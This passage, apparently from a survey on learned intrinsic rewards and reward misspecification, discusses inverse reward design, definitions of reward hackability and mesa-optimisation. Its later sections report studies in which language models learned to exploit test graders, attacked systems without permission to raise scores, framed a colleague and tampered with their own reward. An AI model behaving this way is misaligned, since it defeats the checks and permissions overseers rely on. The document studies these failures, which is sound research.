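| BIRD, the other 11 tasks | The hand-written reward supplied with the task | Yes |

The last two rows apply to the methods that select rewards by score. On 11 of the 21 BIRD tasks, these methods used an existing dense reward to choose among new ones. For an assistive robot, for example, the existing reward already had terms for distance to the target, orientation, speed and contact force. High scores on these tasks show that a language model can improve on a dense reward, but they provide little evidence that it can improve on a sparse one.

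Wins and losses in capture the flag are sparse within a game but usually informative across games, because the system matched agents of similar skill. At the start of training, when no agent could capture a flag, most games were probably draws, but the agents could still learn from the event rewards, whose signs the researchers had chosen.

The 20 two-handed tasks are better evidence. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 15 of them using a score that recorded only success. It could do so because GPT-4 writes a dense reward before any agent has succeeded, and the search needs only one of its candidate rewards to work. If each candidate independently had a one in ten chance of producing an agent that sometimes succeeds, a batch of 16 would contain at least one such candidate 81 per cent of the time. If the chance were one in a hundred, a single batch would usually contain none, but 400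 candidates would contain at least one 98 per cent of the time.

Even when all 16 candidates score zero, GPT-4 receives the component values. These show if the hand has learned to reach the handle but never pulls it, so GPT-4 can add a reward for pulling. LIRPG's meta-gradient would be zero in the same situation, and genetic programming would have to choose among tied programs at random.

ERA-U doesn't use the task score during its search. Instead, a vision-language model rates how far the agent got in each trial, based on 20 frames. ERA-U ranked second overall, behind only ERA-S, the same method using task scores instead of ratings. But ERA-U depends on the model recognizing progress, and the ratings were least accurate for the best agents. For those agents, they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

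Language models can write useful rewards for tasks with sparse scores when the task description or code contains clues about progress. In the twenty-step corridor, a model that read that mistakes end the episode could reward the agent for every step it survived. This would work as well as the designer's bonus for correct steps, without the model needing to know which steps were correct. In a building with one charging dock and a thousand identical offices, the code might contain no such clue. The model could then do little better than reward the agent for entering offices it had not yet visited, which is again a curiosity bonus.

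## When the extrinsic objective is itself wrong

Every method for learning an intrinsic reward treats the extrinsic reward as the final measure of an agent's performance. As Bratman and colleagues state, the optimal reward problem assumes that the human's objective is known from the start, whereas inverse reinforcement learning and preference elicitation try to infer it from a person's behaviour or answers. The objective also has to be correct. An outer loop can detect a harmful heuristic because extrinsic return falls, but it has no other measure for detecting a mistake in the extrinsic reward.

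### Three rewards for a vacuum robot

Suppose a designer wants a vacuum robot to remove dust from a floor, and writes an extrinsic reward of 1 for every gram it picks up. The robot can also empty its bin onto the floor and pick up the same dust again, an old textbook example of a badly written reward. The designer trains one robot on each of three candidate rewards:

| Reward the robot learns from | Grams picked up (written objective) | Grams removed for good (intended objective) |
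|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward alone | 10 | 10 |
| With a bonus for neglected squares | 14 | 13 |
| With a bonus for emptying the bin | 20 | 4 |

The optimal rewards framework selects the third reward. Running the robots again in new rooms would not change the choice, because the score of 20 is not due to chance. The third reward also satisfies the guarantee that the optimal reward does at least as well as the extrinsic reward, scoring 20 against 10 on the written objective. But the guarantee does not cover the intended objective, on which the score falls from 10 to 4.

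If the designer had tried only the first two rewards, the search would have chosen the second and removed 13 grams, so adding more candidates made the result worse. The first robot did well partly because it never discovered that emptying the bin is rewarded. When the objective is wrong, an agent's limits can protect the designer, and a reward that compensates for those limits removes that protection.

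Learning the reward can fix a bad heuristic but not a bad objective. The bonus that made the bicycle agent ride in circles would have been rejected by an outer loop that measured how often the agent reached the goal. But an outer loop that used the boat race's score would have favored rewards that sent the boat to the lagoon sooner, because it could keep scoring there without finishing the race.

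### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the possibility that the designer has written the wrong reward. They contrast this with the work of Singh and colleagues, in which the agent is limited rather than the designer. They treat the written reward, which they call a proxy, as only evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, judged by the intended reward, in the environments the designer had in mind.

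Rewards in their model are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares on a route. Let w̃ be the written weights and w the intended ones. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

where β sets how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

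P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually impractical because each term requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

Suppose the designer can write one of two rewards. In training, one sends the robot along a dirt path and the other sends it over four squares of grass. The intended weight on grass is either −1 or 1 per square, the intended weight on lava is either 0 or −6, and all four combinations start out equally likely. The designer writes the reward that leads to the dirt path. With β = 1, a designer who dislikes grass would do so with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98, and one who likes grass with probability 0.02. The weight on lava doesn't affect these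 probabilities, because neither path crosses lava. The robot should therefore assign a probability of 98 per cent to the designer disliking grass and leave the probability of the designer disliking lava at 50 per cent, whatever weight the written reward gives to lava.

This uncertainty also has to affect the robot's plans. Suppose each move costs 1, the direct route takes five moves and crosses one lava square, and a detour takes nine. The average lava weight is −3, so a robot that maximises expected reward scores the direct route at −8 and the detour at −9, and takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst reward among those it considers plausible. The direct route then scores −11, and the robot takes the detour.

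"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on small maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava, but the training map gave no evidence about its weight in the reward. In another, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but in the test one sensor's readings for lava matched grass and the other's matched the target. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava in fewer runs than robots that took the written reward literally.

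The harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the researchers fitted the written reward directly to these numbers, using examples of dirt, grass and the target, inverse reward design worked almost as well as in the simple versions. When they first trained a classifier to sort squares into these three types, every method did much worse. The classifier had to assign lava squares to one of the three types, and it sometimes labelled them as the target.

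A robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the intended one. The researchers set the proxy rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the test doesn't show that real designers make the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

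Inverse reward design covers objectives that work in training but fail in new environments. It could help the vacuum robot if its bin was sealed during training, because rewarding it for picking up dust would then have produced the same behaviour as rewarding it for removing dust, and the robot would remain uncertain which one the designer meant. But if the robot emptied its bin onto the floor during training, the method would count that behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted.

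Using more environments can reduce the uncertainty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as observations of one intended reward. It reports that this approach takes designers less work and leads to better performance than writing a single reward for all the environments.

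### When a proxy cannot be exploited

A designer might hope to write an objective that leaves things out but is still safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when this is possible. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, moving from one policy to the other improves the first return and worsens the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. The vacuum robot's objectives are hackable, since going from the second robot to the third raises one score from 14 to 20 and lowers the other from 13 to 4.

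One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, the written reward and the owner's true reward are an unhackable pair. Leaving out the kitchen changes the difference in value between two sets of rooms by at most 1, which is never enough to reverse the owner's preference.

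That safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which is worth 1.5 to the owner and 0.5 by the written reward. Another policy cleans only the attic and is worth 1 by both. The second policy scores higher on the written reward, even though the owner prefers the first.

The main theorem generalises this. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If the two rewards weight these visits differently enough to produce different rankings, some small change in the visits raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies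 are considered, because small changes are still possible. Such changes may not be possible within a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the policies in the list differ in what they visit, there is always at least one unhackable simplification or variant of the reward that neither ranks them identically to the original nor gives them all the same return.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It includes reversals of any size, even those involving policies that training would be very unlikely to find. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would score badly on a dishwashing reward and well on human values. The two rewards are therefore hackable, but this is no reason to worry about the robot. Hackability shows only that exploitation is possible. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues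 in which optimising a hand-built proxy led to exploitation in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under the new definition, a written reward is hackable if it correlates with the intended reward under some reference policy, but its optimal policy does worse than the reference policy on the intended reward. If the first vacuum robot is the reference and the third robot's behaviour is the best possible for picking up dust, the written reward is hackable, because the third robot's intended return of 4 is less than the first robot's 10. If the second robot's behaviour were the best possible, the reward would not be hackable, because that robot's intended return is 13. This definition is closer to what a designer cares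 about, but checking it requires knowing the intended return.

Skalse and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to learning a policy rather than as specifications to optimise. The optimal rewards framework already treats the intrinsic reward as an aid, since an outer loop checks the results of using it, but it still treats the extrinsic reward as a specification.

### Language models and faulty graders

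Developers often train language models on programming problems, using an automatic grader that runs tests on the model's code. The written objective is to pass the tests, though the developers intend the model to solve the problem. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute deliberately made such graders exploitable and trained four open models with them. They wanted to know whether the models would learn the exploits and whether learning them would change the models' behaviour elsewhere.

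In one set of runs, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. In another set, the prompts didn't mention the exploits, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. Two of the four then learned to exploit the grader.

The effects on other behaviour were inconsistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of misaligned answers over six tests. The highest average was 6.4 per cent in the runs with prompts and 12.8 per cent in the runs with documents. Almost 11 of those 12.8 points came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials. That model's control, which had the same training but a grader it could not exploit, had also drifted towards misalignment. For two models, the documents raised the average before any reinforcement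 learning, so exploiting the grader can't explain all of the change.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, report a stronger effect in a much larger experiment at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable, and it learned to cheat during training. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model attacked systems it had no permission to touch to get a better score. It never did this before the training. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of faulty graders from the effect of more reinforcement learning, and the researchers call their conclusion tentative.

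The same model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misaligned action that would earn a high reward, so an ordinary behavioural test could miss the problem. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in an OpenAI model that had learned to exploit programming tests. The model scored 0 per cent on the paper's main misalignment test, but a measure of its deception about tools rose during training, while the same measure fell in the comparison model.

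These experiments don't test learned intrinsic rewards, because the same grader both defined success and guided learning. But an outer loop that used these graders to compare candidate rewards would favour the rewards that led a model to an exploit soonest.

### Learned rewards and learned goals

Even when the extrinsic reward is correct, the framework by design trains the agent on a different one. Sorg and colleagues advise that limited agents "should often be given goals (rewards) that are distinct from the designer's goals". The outer loop selects such a reward because it worked in the training environments, which does not establish how the agent will behave in others.

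Evolution is the usual comparison. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe it as an optimiser that selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced human brains, which pursue other things, such as food and company. People can also decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

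Their explanation of why selection favours substitute goals resembles the case for optimal rewards. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Because stubbing a toe hurts, the child doesn't need to make that calculation. Similarly, the penalty for thirst in Hungry-Thirsty meant the agent didn't have to learn that drinking leads to eating.

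The risk is that the substitute matches the objective in training but not in new environments. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and training would not distinguish the two. In new mazes with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would competently go to the wrong place. An outer loop choosing between a reward for doors and a reward for red things would face the same ambiguity. If redness were easier for the agent to detect, the agent would learn faster from the reward for red things, and the outer loop would select that reward.

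But the reward function that trains an agent is distinct from any goal the agent holds. Hubinger and colleagues define a *mesa-optimiser* as a trained model that searches for actions or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it, and they call that objective the *mesa-objective*. A trained policy may instead be a collection of habits, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues say that a table that learns the right output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimiser, which rules out the Q-learners in Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes.

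With a neural-network policy such as LIRPG's, the intrinsic reward changes the policy's weights during training. Deleting the reward network afterwards would not change what the finished policy does. If the policy pursues a goal, that goal could be the intrinsic reward, the extrinsic reward or something that correlated with both in training, and reading the reward function would not show which.

The comparison with mesa-optimisation fits planning agents best. An agent trained with PGRD searches for plans that score well on its learned reward every time it acts, so the learned reward is the objective of its search. However, the designer wrote the planner and can inspect the reward, unlike a mesa-objective hidden in a network. Inspecting the reward may not reveal a recognisable goal, because a flexible reward can encode a policy instead.

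Hubinger and colleagues suggest, as a possible safeguard, a related design in which a fixed planner uses a model trained to predict the extrinsic reward. Training would penalise a wrong prediction even if it led to good behaviour, whereas PGRD keeps an inaccurate reward whenever the resulting behaviour scores well.

Another of their categories, *suboptimality alignment*, is therefore especially relevant. It describes a system that behaves well only because of some flaw in its reasoning. Their example is a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans only until it corrects that belief. The Acrobot reward worked similarly, since a stronger learner could have collected more of it by never finishing the task.

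Some evidence suggests that language models can come to pursue the score itself. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's model o3 favoured the grader's preferences when they conflicted with human instructions, and did so more strongly as training went on. Qi and colleagues likewise describe their model as seeking reward within the current episode, but found no evidence that it sought reward beyond that. These findings about particular models don't establish that training on a reward generally produces a desire for it.

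### Whether the outer loop can keep correcting the reward

A defender of the framework can reply that the reward need not stay fixed, since a critic-agent like that of Bratman and colleagues can keep adjusting it. If the doors turn blue and returns fall, the critic can stop rewarding red things. It can make this correction within one agent's lifetime, whereas evolution can correct human tastes only over generations.

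This is a good reply when the extrinsic reward is correct, arrives often and keeps arriving after deployment. A simulator can score every training episode, but a robot deployed in someone's house may have nothing that measures whether the floor is clean. The critic then has nothing to learn from, and the agent keeps whatever reward it had when training ended.

Even with a measurement, the correction may never start. If an agent always went to red objects and never to a blue door, every extrinsic return would be zero, and the reward for red things would stay in place unless the agent reached a door by accident. The correction can also come too late. A robot that drives into lava provides a very clear extrinsic return, but it is destroyed and can't try again.

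If the extrinsic reward is wrong, continued correction makes matters worse. A critic that counted grams picked up would adjust the reward to reverse any decline in bin-emptying. Correction also makes matters worse if the agent can interfere with the measurement. The model that Qi and colleagues trained was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and a critic that learned from falsified returns would reinforce the tampering.
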